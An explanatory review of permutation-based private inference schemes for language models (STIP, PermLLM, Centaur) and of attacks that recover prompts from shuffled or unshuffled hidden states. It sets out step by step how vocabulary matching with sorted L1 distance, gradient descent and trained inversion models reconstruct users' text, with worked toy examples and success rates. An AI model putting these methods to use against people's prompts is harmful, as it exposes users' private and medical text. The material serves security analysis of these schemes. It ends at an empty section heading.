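# Attacks that recover prompts from permuted hidden states of language models

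## What does a server see when it runs a model on permuted data?

Permutation-based private inference methods run a language model on someone else's computer without showing that computer the prompt. One party receives the model's internal numbers in a shuffled order, computes on them, and passes on a shuffled result, which someone who knows the shuffle then puts back in order. Three such schemes, STIP, PermLLM and Centaur, appeared in 2023 and 2024. Their inventors wanted to avoid encrypted computation, which is thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and they argued that nobody could guess the shuffle. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered prompts without guessing the shuffle.

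Few people can run a large model at home. *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* (Pal, 2025) calculates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), would need about 32 data-centre graphics processors, costing more than $800,000. So users rent machines, and whoever runs those machines can ordinarily read what the users type. A company with a proprietary model also has to worry that customers could copy the model if it ran on their devices. STIP, PermLLM and Centaur all aim to hide the prompt from the model's owner and the model from the user.

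### From a prompt to a matrix

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many current models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. The embedding table assigns each token a starting vector of d numbers. d is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7b, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. A prompt of N tokens becomes a matrix with N rows and d columns.

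This matrix passes through a stack of layers, typically 30 to 60, each of which outputs another N by d matrix. Each row of a layer's output is the hidden state of one token position. After the last layer, a weight matrix converts a hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Most of a layer is matrix multiplication. In the first half, attention, the layer multiplies every row by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot products of all queries with all keys form an N by N table of scores. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each position receives the sum of the values weighted by its row. The second half, the feed-forward block, processes each row separately. It multiplies the row by a matrix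 to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function such as GeLU to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to d numbers. The layer also rescales each row with layer normalisation.

Models that generate text, such as the GPT and LLaMA families, restrict attention with a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets each position's scores for later positions to minus infinity, so later tokens get zero weight. The third hidden state therefore depends only on the first three tokens. If two prompts both begin "The patient has" and differ only in the diagnosis that follows, their hidden states for the shared opening are the same at every layer.

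### Why shuffle instead of encrypting?

The established alternative is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate together and none of them alone learns the input. Its usual form for language models is additive secret sharing. To share the number 7, its owner might give one party 103 and the other −96; each share looks random until somebody adds the two. Sums are easy, because each party adds up its own shares. Products take some preparation. A helper deals out shares of random numbers u, v and w with w = uv, the parties reveal x − u and y − v, and they rebuild the product from

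xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + u(y − v) + w.

The random u and v disguise x and y, and every term on the right is something that the parties can compute in shares.

Softmax and GeLU take more steps. Protocols approximate them with polynomials or evaluate them as Boolean circuits, and the parties must exchange messages repeatedly. Pal cites figures from MPCFormer, an earlier protocol, in which GeLU needs about four times as much communication as the matrix multiplications and softmax about fifteen times as much. The totals are impractically high even for small models. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 881 seconds for one run of BERT-base, a model of roughly 110 million parameters, over a wide-area network, with 865 of those seconds spent moving 66 GB of intermediate data. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) cites more than 25 minutes and 90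 GiB of traffic for a single token from GPT-2 under a protocol called CipherGPT.

Shuffling a vector lets a server compute the model's nonlinear functions without learning which number belongs where, and it takes little computation because it uses no cryptography. In Pal's example, the vector is (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1). GeLU acts on each entry separately and gives (0.1854, −0.1543, 0.4354, 0.0540). If the vector is first shuffled into (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3), GeLU gives (0.4354, −0.1543, 0.0540, 0.1854), and reversing the shuffle yields the original result.

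Softmax is slightly different, because it divides the exponential of each entry by the sum of the exponentials across the row. That sum does not depend on the order of the entries, so shuffling the same vector, applying softmax and then undoing the shuffle gives (0.2764, 0.1242, 0.3731, 0.2263), the same result as applying softmax directly. The same holds for layer normalisation, since the mean and spread of a row do not depend on order either. For both functions, the shuffle must keep each entry in its original row.

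Matrix multiplication works on shuffled data only if the weights are shuffled to match, because each weight applies to a particular entry. If π is a permutation matrix (all zeros except for a single 1 in each row and column), then xπ is x with its columns shuffled, and multiplying π by its transpose πᵀ gives the identity. Hence (xπ)(πᵀW) = xW. A designer can therefore shuffle data and weights together without using cryptography, as in STIP, or keep secret sharing for the multiplications and shuffle only at the nonlinear steps, as in PermLLM. Centaur combines the two approaches.

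### Which numbers move

The hidden-state matrix at some layer has rows h(1), …, h(N). A sequence permutation σ reorders the rows, which hides the order of the tokens. A hidden-dimension permutation reorders the d numbers inside a row. The designer may use one shuffle π for every row or, for stronger protection, draw a separate shuffle πᵢ for each. A factorized-2D permutation applies a separate shuffle inside each row and then shuffles the rows. The last column of the table gives the number of possible arrangements for a toy matrix of two rows and four columns.

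| Permutation | What the observer holds | Possible arrangements | N = 2, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | h(σ(1)), …, h(σ(N)) | N! | 2 |
| Hidden-dimension, one shuffle for all rows | π(h(1)), …, π(h(N)) | d! | 24 |
| Hidden-dimension, separate shuffles | π₁(h(1)), …, π_N(h(N)) | (d!)^N | 576 |
| Factorized-2D | π₁(h(σ(1))), …, π_N(h(σ(N))) | N!(d!)^N | 1,152 |

For an elementwise function such as GeLU, a designer can even shuffle all N × d entries, which gives (Nd)! possible arrangements, or 40,320 for the toy matrix.

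Yuan and colleagues rejected the sequence permutation for two reasons. First, a six-token prompt has only 720 possible orders, so an attacker can try them all. Second, the causal mask reveals the order. A server that computes attention on reordered rows needs a mask reordered in the same way. In the original mask, which is public, the first position may attend to one token, the second to two, and so on, so the server can recover the order by counting the open entries in each row of the reordered mask.

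### STIP: the cloud computes on shuffled data and weights

While running their own campus chatbot and car-cabin assistant, Yuan and colleagues observed that model developers often rent the machines that serve their models. They therefore designed STIP for three parties: a developer who owns the weights, a cloud server that does the computing, and a user who owns the prompt. They assume that the developer and server do not pool what they know. They also assume that each party is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. PermLLM and Centaur make the same assumption.

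Before any prompt arrives, the developer draws a random shuffle π of the d hidden dimensions, another shuffle for the output scores, and three more for the inside of each layer. The developer rearranges every weight matrix to match and sends the rearranged model to the server. The user receives the embedding table, π and the output shuffle, but nothing about the layers in between. To run a prompt, the user looks up the token vectors locally to form the matrix x, and sends xπ. The server then runs an ordinary forward pass with its rearranged weights. To compute the queries, it multiplies xπ by πᵀWπ₁ and obtains xWπ₁, which is the correct queries with the entries in each row shuffled by π₁. The last matrix of each block restores π, so the entries in each row leave a layer in the same shuffled order as they entered. The user reverses the shuffle on the returned scores, and Yuan and colleagues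 prove that the result equals the original model's output. Each new token needs another round trip because the user has to choose it and embed it.

At every layer, the server sees the true hidden states in their original sequence, but with the d entries of each row rearranged in a secret order that all rows share. (Thomas and colleagues define the hidden-dimension permutation with a separate shuffle for each row, which is harder to attack than STIP's shared one.) The server also sees the attention scores unpermuted, because queries and keys carry the same permutation π₁, which cancels when the server multiplies them: Qπ₁(Kπ₁)ᵀ = QKᵀ. Luo and colleagues pointed out this exposure and reconstructed input text from such scores.

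Yuan and colleagues considered a server that learns one unpermuted prompt. Such a server could recover π by comparing the columns of x with those of xπ. The developer therefore keeps the inner shuffles private, which protects the weights, and replaces π from time to time, or even after every use, which protects later prompts.

*STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the published version of the system, which keeps this construction and adds trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect. The trusted hardware performs the embedding step and multiplies each row of xπ by a random number that changes with every query. This is meant to stop a cloud that poses as a user from copying the model. In a three-month deployment on a proprietary 70-billion-parameter model, the system handled more than 100 million tokens with ten different sets of shuffles,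 and responses took 12% longer than without protection.

### PermLLM: the user computes on shuffled values

In *PermLLM*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept secret sharing for the linear layers and looked for a more efficient way to compute the nonlinear ones. A model provider and a user run the computation together, while a third party only prepares random numbers beforehand. The provider and user each hold a share of every intermediate value, so neither can read it.

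At a nonlinear function f the two parties convert their shares of x into a shuffled plaintext. Call the shares x₀ (the provider's) and x₁ (the user's). In advance, the provider tells the helper the shuffle π. The helper draws random vectors r₀ and r₁, gives both to the user, and gives the provider the difference π(r₀) − r₁. During the run the user sends x₁ − r₀, and the provider adds up

π(x₀) + π(x₁ − r₀) + π(r₀) − r₁ = π(x) − r₁.

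The user holds r₁, so once the provider sends its sum, the user has π(x) unencrypted and computes f(π(x)) with ordinary arithmetic. The parties then run the same procedure with the inverse shuffle to get shares of f(x). The formal algorithms give π to the provider, although one sentence of the paper has the user choose it, which would defeat the purpose of the shuffle.

GeLU allows all entries to be shuffled freely. Zheng and colleagues introduced the factorized-2D permutation for softmax and layer normalisation. They also shuffle the final scores, so the user picks a position in the shuffled list and retrieves the matching token number through an encrypted lookup. With this design, ChatGLM-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, produced a token about every three seconds on a fast wide-area connection.

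In PermLLM, the user, who wrote the prompt, sees the shuffled values, while the provider, which runs the model, sees only shares. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), a paper on a competing scheme, assigns the roles in the same way. On this reading, the shuffle mainly protects the provider, because the user would learn something about the weights from unshuffled intermediate values. Zheng and colleagues note, for example, that a user who collected enough plain score vectors would gain information about the embedding table.

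### Centaur: the cloud again, but only at the nonlinear steps

Luo and colleagues designed Centaur to close two gaps they saw in STIP, which exposed the attention scores and gave the user the embedding table. Centaur has the same three parties as STIP: the developer, the cloud and the user. The developer shuffles the weights, gives the shuffled weights to the cloud and tells the user how the hidden dimension was shuffled. The user splits the input into two shares, one for the developer and one for the cloud. Linear layers need no communication, because the developer and the cloud can each multiply their own share by the shuffled weights. Only the products inside attention, where both factors are secret, require the full multiplication protocol.

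At softmax, GeLU and layer normalisation, the shares become shuffled plaintext. Luo and colleagues describe this happening on the cloud. In their algorithm for each function, the developer sends its share to the cloud, which adds the two shares, computes on the result and returns a new share to the developer. Their security analysis and attack experiments also place the shuffled values on the cloud platform. Thomas and colleagues, in their summary of the scheme, instead have the developer combine the shares and see the shuffled hidden states. Only Luo and colleagues' version makes sense of the design, because the developer generated the shuffle and could reverse it immediately. The labels may have caused the mix-up, since "P1" stands for the developer in the STIP paper and for the cloud in the Centaur paper.

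The original STIP also hides the embedding table from the server, but in Centaur, Luo and colleagues list the table among the shuffled weights that the developer sends to the cloud. Thomas and colleagues treat it as hidden in both systems, which is a similar discrepancy. The Centaur cloud thus holds a complete model with its columns out of order. At each nonlinear step, it also sees the user's intermediate values in shuffled form, now including the attention scores. Even with the extra messages, Centaur ran 5 to 30 times faster than the secret-sharing systems Luo and colleagues compared it with.

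### The number of possible shuffles

All three groups argue that exposing shuffled values is safe because there are too many possible orders to search. A vector of 4,096 entries has 4096! orders, a number with more than 13,000 digits. Yuan and colleagues put the server's chance of guessing π at 1/d! and call the likelihood of a successful attack negligible. Zheng and colleagues draw the same conclusion from 4096! > 2^43250. Their smallest case is the table of attention scores, which has one row for each attention head (the parallel units into which a layer divides its attention). They shuffle both the rows and the entries within each row. With at least 32 heads, shuffling the rows alone gives at least 32! arrangements, or about 2^117. Luo and colleagues work with smaller models. For d = 1,280, the width of GPT-2 Large, they give the odds as one in 2^11372, and for d = 768 they argue that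 a machine performing 10^18 operations a second could not finish the search in any reasonable time. Pal, Choi and colleagues, who went on to attack the schemes, restate this argument in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* by comparing the roughly 10^2567 orders of a thousand numbers with the roughly 10^82 atoms in the universe.

Two of the groups saw that shuffling leaves the set of numbers unchanged. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of permutation schemes that work on raw data, where the set might consist of recognisable English words, and they argue that STIP avoids it by shuffling internal activations. Zheng and colleagues described how an adversary could run every possible prompt through the model and check which one produces the observed set of numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt has 10^250 possible wordings. Zheng and colleagues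 considered the attack a concern only under extreme conditions because it requires exponential computing power, and they added that in PermLLM the provider never sees the shuffled values anyway.

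## How can a prompt be read from hidden states that are not shuffled?

If a model has a causal mask, an attacker can test a prompt one token at a time, which makes the search short enough to finish. Zheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker would have to test whole prompts when they counted 10^250 possible wordings for a 50-token prompt. In vocabulary matching, the token-by-token attack built by Thomas and colleagues, the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model and compares the results with the observed hidden states to recover each token in turn. Thomas and colleagues first tried it on unshuffled hidden states.

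Hidden states leave users' machines unshuffled in collaborative inference, where several computers each run some of a model's layers because none of them could hold the whole model. Petals, a system built by Hugging Face and Yandex Research, keeps the embedding table and the first few layers on the user's machine and sends the hidden states to other participants, who run the remaining layers. A participant who runs layer 10 receives the full N by d matrix from layer 9, with all rows and columns in their original order. In June 2026, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh were still designing protections for this setting in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*.

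### One token at a time

Suppose the attacker has the model's weights and the output h(1), …, h(N) of layer l. The attacker runs the model on every possible one-token prompt, stopping each run at layer l. With a vocabulary of V tokens, this gives V hidden states, and the one that matches h(1) reveals the first token. The attacker then runs all V two-token prompts that begin with that token and looks for the one whose second hidden state matches h(2). The attacker recovers the remaining tokens in the same way, one at a time.

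If the prompt is "The patient has diabetes", with one token per word, the attacker knows "The patient has" by the fourth round. The attacker then runs the model on that text followed by each possible next token, such as "been", "a" or "diabetes". Only "diabetes" should reproduce h(4).

The causal mask lets the attacker confirm each token without knowing the text after it. In a model such as BERT, where every position attends to every other, the first token's hidden state h(1) would depend on the whole prompt, and the attacker could not reproduce it by running the model on the first token alone.

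The attacker therefore needs at most V runs for each of N tokens, or V × N in total, rather than one run for each of the V^N possible prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of V = 128,256 tokens, so for a 50-token prompt, V × N is about 6.4 million, while V^N is about 10^255. Doubling the prompt to 100 tokens doubles V × N but squares V^N.

The search also relies on non-collision, the property that different candidate tokens produce hidden states far enough apart to distinguish. If M candidates matched at every step, the attacker would have to follow all of them, which would leave M^N possible prompts after N tokens. Even with M = 2, there would be about 10^15 possibilities after 50 tokens. In the experiments, the hidden states were well separated.

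### Why the attacker cannot ask for an exact match

Even with the right token, the attacker's run will not reproduce h(n) to the last digit. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Differences in hardware and software settings, which the attacker may not know, also change the digits.

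Thomas and colleagues therefore measure the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between entries, from the candidate's hidden state to h(n). The program accepts a token as soon as this distance falls below a threshold ε. If no token in the vocabulary passes, it takes the nearest one. If ε is too low, the program wastes time by rejecting the right token and searching the rest of the vocabulary before coming back to it. If ε is too high, the program may accept a wrong token before it reaches the right one.

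They tuned the threshold ε separately for each model and layer, using a ternary search on 50 prompts. The search tries two values inside a range, discards the end of the range next to the worse one, and repeats. An attacker could do this in advance with a copy of the model and some ordinary text. The best thresholds generally rose with depth, perhaps because small numerical differences spread as they pass through more layers. For Llama, ε was 0.6 after layer 1 and 156 after layer 26. Over 4,096 entries, those totals allow an average difference of about 0.00015 and 0.04 per entry.

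### From many hours to two minutes

Recovering a 50-token prompt took many hours because it required V × N runs. Thomas and colleagues cut this to about two minutes with two changes.

One way to shorten the search is to use a proposal model, a language model that reads the tokens recovered so far and ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next. The attacker tests the likely tokens first, so after "The patient has", "been" is tested long before "volcano". Thomas and colleagues used the attacked model itself as the proposal model and found the right token after about 100 candidates, whereas an arbitrary order would require testing half the vocabulary on average. They report that this reduces the number of candidates by a factor of more than 1,000, which fits the 256,000-token vocabulary of Gemma, one of their two test models. For Llama's smaller vocabulary, the factor would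 be about 640.

The other change avoids repeated work. All candidates in a round share the tokens recovered so far, so the program computes the keys and values of those tokens once and stores them. Each candidate then requires calculations for only one new row. Ordinary text generation also stores keys and values, but reuses them only within a single growing text. On ten test prompts, sharing them among candidates made the attack about 20 times faster on average, with a range of 15 to 30 times.

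### Nearly every prompt recovered

Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Some came from a part gathered after the models' training data, so that the proposal model could not have memorized them. The attack was run on 1,000 prompts that had not been used for tuning, each cut to at most 50 tokens. The table gives the threshold and the perfect decoding rate, the share of prompts recovered with every token correct and in order.

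| Layer | Gemma: threshold ε | Gemma: perfect decoding | Llama: threshold ε | Llama: perfect decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 100% | 0.6 | 100% |
| 6 | 70 | 100% | 7.1 | 100% |
| 11 | 204 | 100% | 18.3 | 100% |
| 16 | 293 | 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 21 | 400 | 100% | 76 | 99.9% |
| 26 | 318 | 100% | 156 | 99.7% |

The attack missed one Llama prompt at layer 21 and three at layer 26. Most errors involved unexpected formatting characters, such as line breaks or hyphens. The proposal model ranked another token higher, and because that token's distance was below ε, the program accepted it without testing the correct one, which would usually have been closer. Accidental repetitions, as in "the price price was high", sometimes caused the same mistake, but grammatical ones, as in "he had had an operation", did not. An attacker with more time could avoid these errors by testing the whole vocabulary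 at every step and choosing the nearest token.

Prompts were limited to 50 tokens because computing power was short. In a few trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens, the attack still recovered nearly all of them perfectly. However, text from web pages is fairly predictable. A password or an account number would be harder for the proposal model to predict, so the search would take longer, although it would never need more than V runs per token.

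### Other versions of the same search

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) state in *Hidden No More*, the published version of the work, that to their knowledge nobody had described the attack before or shown that it worked in practice. But Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already described the same token-by-token search in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, about two months before the preprint. They argued that it would recover the prompt perfectly but considered it intractable, because it needs a pass through the model for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

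They shortened the list of candidates instead. Their program first estimates the input vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them until the model's output is close to the observed hidden states. At each position it then tests only the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the estimate and those to which a separate language model assigns high probability. In the hardest case they tried, four participants shared Llama-65B and the attacker ran the last quarter of the layers. The attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. It still recovered 85.4% on Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, when the attacker knew the original weights but not the changes to the other participants' layers.

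If the right token is missing from the short list, this attack cannot find it. One review began "I was on JP650 the evening departure", and the program returned "I on pp250: evening:". It recovered almost everything after that correctly, so early mistakes need not prevent it from recovering later tokens. Thomas and colleagues' program can keep going down its list until a token matches, using the threshold to determine when to stop. They showed that the complete search is computationally feasible, although on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters rather than 65 billion.

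Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that their version of the search, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt in at most V × N steps with probability one, under standard assumptions about how the model was initialised and trained. If the observed state contains some error, the right token is still the nearest candidate as long as the error is less than half the smallest gap between any two candidates.

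SipIt uses the model's gradients, rather than the likelihood of the text, to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered them all, but took about 65 minutes per prompt. One in ten of the prompts was a random string of tokens, for which a proposal model would have been little help.

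Nikolaou and colleagues also attacked two larger models whose weights had been rounded to four bits, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. They recovered every token, taking 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral-7B and 549 for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, they tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm stops at the first candidate below ε, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it has to score the entire vocabulary before choosing a token.

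### Working backwards with gradient descent

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, also ruled out brute-force search. They estimated all the input vectors together by gradient descent, rather than using the causal mask to break the search into steps, and then replaced each vector with the token whose embedding was most similar. In deep layers, the gradients became enormous and the estimates became inaccurate. For those layers, they described each input vector as a mixture of fixed basis vectors and adjusted only the proportions, which kept the gradients manageable.

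They tested both methods on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The direct method produced the result for layer 2 below, and the mixture method produced the others. The F1 score measures the overlap between the recovered tokens and the true ones, and a complete match scores 100.

| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
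| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

These figures are well below the 99.7% or more from vocabulary matching, and they depend much more on layer depth. The models and prompts differ, but so does the last step of the method. In one long prompt, Dong and colleagues' program returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the embedding of "boyfriend" was closest to its estimated vector. The correct token was third closest. Vocabulary matching would have run both words through the model and compared the results with the original hidden state.

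Gradient descent can handle very long prompts. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 score of 86.9. They call this nearly perfect, which is somewhat overstated given how many tokens were wrong or missing, but a reader could follow most of the text. With the best settings, the average F1 scores on their longest medical and mental-health prompts were 96.7 and 97.9, though the attack recovered none of these prompts without errors.

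Some models were much easier to attack than others. Dong and colleagues recovered up to 64% of long coding prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 13% from the general-purpose Qwen2.5. Both models were more vulnerable than Llama-3. The researchers suspect that extra bias terms in Qwen's attention layers are responsible, but they did not test this.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights cannot run candidates through a private copy of the model, but may still be able to send prompts through the shared system and record the resulting hidden states. The attacker can then use these pairs of text and hidden states to train an inversion model, a network that predicts the original tokens. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) trains a small classifier that predicts each token from the hidden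 state at its position.

The classifier can ignore the surrounding text because each hidden state depends mostly on the token at its own position. Luo, Yu and Xiao compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the hidden states differed greatly at the changed word and only slightly at the words after it. A wrong guess at one position therefore does not affect the next. The method also works on BERT, since it does not depend on a causal mask.

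The classifier's accuracy depends on its training text. When the attacker had text of the same kind as the victim's prompts, the classifier correctly identified more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested, in four models. A GPT-2 classifier trained on Wikipedia reached 98% on Wikipedia text at a late layer but only 61% on a set of questions, where about a quarter of the tokens had never appeared in training. To get training examples of the missing tokens, Luo, Yu and Xiao placed each one at the end of many random sequences and ran those through the model. This usually raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

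Their summary gives a figure above 90% for this improved attack too, but some results were lower. On prompts containing names, dates and other personal details, it recovered 97% of tokens from the input to layer 2 of Microsoft's Phi-3.5, 84% from the input to layer 18 and 81% from the output of the last layer. By comparison, two older inversion methods recovered at most 31% on the same model.

The random sequences required about 73 million tokens of queries, which would cost $183 at OpenAI's price for GPT-4o. Luo, Yu and Xiao also designed an attack for someone with a small budget and no sample text. It sends each vocabulary token through the model as little as once, labels the victim's hidden states using nearest neighbours and a classifier, and fills the gaps with a language model. For Phi-3.5 this took 32,064 tokens, or eight cents at the same price. On Wikipedia text it recovered 92%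 of tokens at layer 2, 40% at layer 18 and 14% after the last layer. Sixteen times as many queries raised those figures to nearly 100%, 60% and 31%.

Dong and colleagues trained a larger inversion model that treats the whole matrix of hidden states as a text to translate. From the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it exactly recovered 61% of short prompts similar to its training data, with an F1 score of 96.9. On longer prompts from another collection, exact recovery fell to 13% and the F1 score to 65.8. An inversion model trained on general instructions could not produce meaningful text from the hidden states of long coding prompts.

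They also considered an attacker who recognises the hidden model as a fine-tuned version of a public one. The attacker trains the public model to imitate the target's hidden states, then applies gradient descent to the imitation. Against a medical version of Llama-3, this attack gave an F1 score of at most 43 on mental-health prompts, compared with 32 when the attacker used the public model unchanged. Small differences in the weights were enough to make the estimated input vectors correspond to the wrong tokens.

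## How does the attack work when the hidden states are shuffled?

An attacker can recover a prompt from shuffled hidden states without first working out the shuffle. In vocabulary matching, the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model and checks which result matches an observed row of hidden states. Thomas and colleagues kept this search and changed only the comparison, so that a row still matches the right token after a shuffle. They built separate versions for the sequence permutation, the hidden-dimension permutation and the factorized-2D permutation, which combines the first two. In tests on two open-weight models, every version recovered at least 97.6% of prompts without an error.

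### Shuffled rows

Under a sequence permutation, the attacker has intact hidden states but does not know their positions. Suppose the prompt is again "The patient has diabetes", and its rows arrive in the order "has", "diabetes", "The", "patient". The attacker runs every one-token prompt and compares each result with all four rows. The prompt "The" reproduces the third row, so the attacker records "The" as the first token and removes that row. Next, the attacker runs every two-token prompt that begins with "The" and compares the results with the three remaining rows. "The patient" reproduces the fourth row. Two more rounds yield "has" and "diabetes".

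The causal mask lets the attacker recover the order of the shuffled rows. Exactly one row depends on a single token, one depends on two tokens, and so on. The attacker cannot mistake "patient" for the first word, because attention has mixed information from "The" into the row for "patient", and running "patient" on its own gives different numbers. Each match therefore reveals both a token and its position.

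This works only after at least one attention step. Before the first layer, each row is the token's starting vector. If the model has not added position information to those vectors, an observer could identify the tokens in the prompt but not their order.

This weakness affects long prompts even if the attacker never sees the mask, unlike the weaknesses that led Yuan and colleagues to reject shuffled rows for STIP.

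The attacker still needs at most V × N runs of the model, but more comparisons. Each candidate is compared with N rows in the first round, N − 1 in the second, and so on, which adds up to N(N + 1)/2. For a 50-token prompt, that is 1,275 comparisons for each vocabulary entry instead of 50. But each comparison takes only about 4,096 subtractions, while running one candidate through a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes hundreds of millions of multiplications. The two speed-ups from the unshuffled attack still work, because the proposal model and the stored keys and values affect only the attacker's own runs.

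Shuffling the rows gives the attack more ways to make mistakes. In the unshuffled attack, the hidden states of different candidates only had to differ from each other at the same position. Here they must also differ from the hidden states at all other positions, since a candidate could come within the threshold ε of the wrong row. Such a mistake would also remove a row that the attack needs to recover a later token.

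### Shuffled entries

A hidden-dimension permutation shuffles the entries within each row but keeps the rows in order. The ordinary L1 distance is useless here because it compares entries by position. Thomas and colleagues replaced it with the sorted L1 distance, which sorts both vectors from smallest to largest and then adds up the absolute differences. Two shuffled copies of the same vector become identical once sorted.

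A toy model with three tokens and four hidden dimensions shows the difference. Its one-token prompts produce these hidden states:

- a = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1)
- b = (0.3, 0.5, −0.7, 0.2)
- c = (0.8, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0)

The attacker observes (0.11, 0.88, 0.41, −0.20), which is one of these vectors after shuffling and a little numerical noise. Without sorting, the L1 distances are 2.18 for a, 2.08 for b and 1.88 for c, so the attacker would choose c. Sorting the observation gives (−0.20, 0.11, 0.41, 0.88), which changes the distances.

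| Token | Sorted hidden state | Differences from the sorted observation | Sorted L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.00 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 | 0.04 |
| b | (−0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.11 + 0.38 | 1.08 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.0, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.01 + 0.08 | 0.30 |

The token is a. The attacker identified it without guessing the shuffle, and can now work out most of the shuffle by comparing values. For example, the 0.88 in second place must be the 0.9 that began in first place. In STIP, where all rows share one shuffle, an attacker could use the recovered positions to put the entries of later rows back in order. The attack does not depend on reordering later rows, so it also works when each row has its own shuffle.

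Noise can change the sorted order. If a vector contains 0.100 and 0.101, a small error in either entry may swap them. This does little to worsen the correct token's match, because pairing two lists in sorted order gives the smallest total difference of any pairing. The sorted distance can therefore never exceed the distance the attacker would have measured without a shuffle.

Sorting can also bring wrong tokens closer to the observation. In the example, b would be 2.48 away from the unshuffled observation, but sorting reduces this to 1.08, while a and c stay at 0.04 and 0.30. The attack therefore needs hidden states that can still be told apart by their sorted values alone. In a real model, each hidden state has thousands of values rather than four.

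### Rows and entries together

For the factorized-2D permutation, the attacker sorts each observed row once and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run a candidate token after the text recovered so far, and take the hidden state of the last position.
2. Sort that hidden state and measure its L1 distance to every sorted row that remains.
3. If any distance is below ε, accept the token. If no candidate in the vocabulary passes, take the candidate and row with the smallest distance.
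4. Remove the matching row and move on to the next token.

To add a second token to the toy example, the model needs some form of attention. Suppose it leaves the first row unchanged and adds half of the first token's vector to the second row. The attacker now observes two rows in an unknown order, each with its own shuffle and some noise:

- row 1: (0.26, −0.50, 0.74, 0.41)
- row 2: (0.11, 0.88, 0.41, −0.20)

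| Round | Candidate prompt | Hidden state of the last token | Sorted distance to row 1 | Sorted distance to row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (0.90, −0.20, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.63 | **0.04** |
| 1 | b | (0.30, 0.50, −0.70, 0.20) | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| 1 | c | (0.80, −0.10, 0.40, 0.00) | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 2 | a a | (1.35, −0.30, 0.60, 0.15) | 1.11 | removed |
| 2 | a b | (0.75, 0.40, −0.50, 0.25) | **0.03** | removed |
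| 2 | a c | (1.25, −0.20, 0.60, 0.05) | 1.21 | removed |

In the first round, a matches row 2, so a is the first token. In the second round, "a b" matches row 1, so the prompt is "a b" and the shuffle reversed its rows. Token b did not match row 1 in the first round because that row also contains half of a. The prompt "b a" would have produced different numbers, with b in one row and (1.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20) in the other.

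The attacker tried none of the 1,152 possible arrangements of this matrix, and needed only six short runs of the model and nine distances.

*Covariant obfuscation*, another approach to private inference, disguises the tokens and the weights together. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes vocabulary matching in the same two steps, where sorting removes one shuffle and nearest-neighbour matching recovers the other. In that paper, the attacker applies the steps to weight matrices, comparing sorted rows of the shuffled matrix with sorted rows of the original to undo a secret relabelling of the tokens.

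### How often the attacks recover the whole prompt

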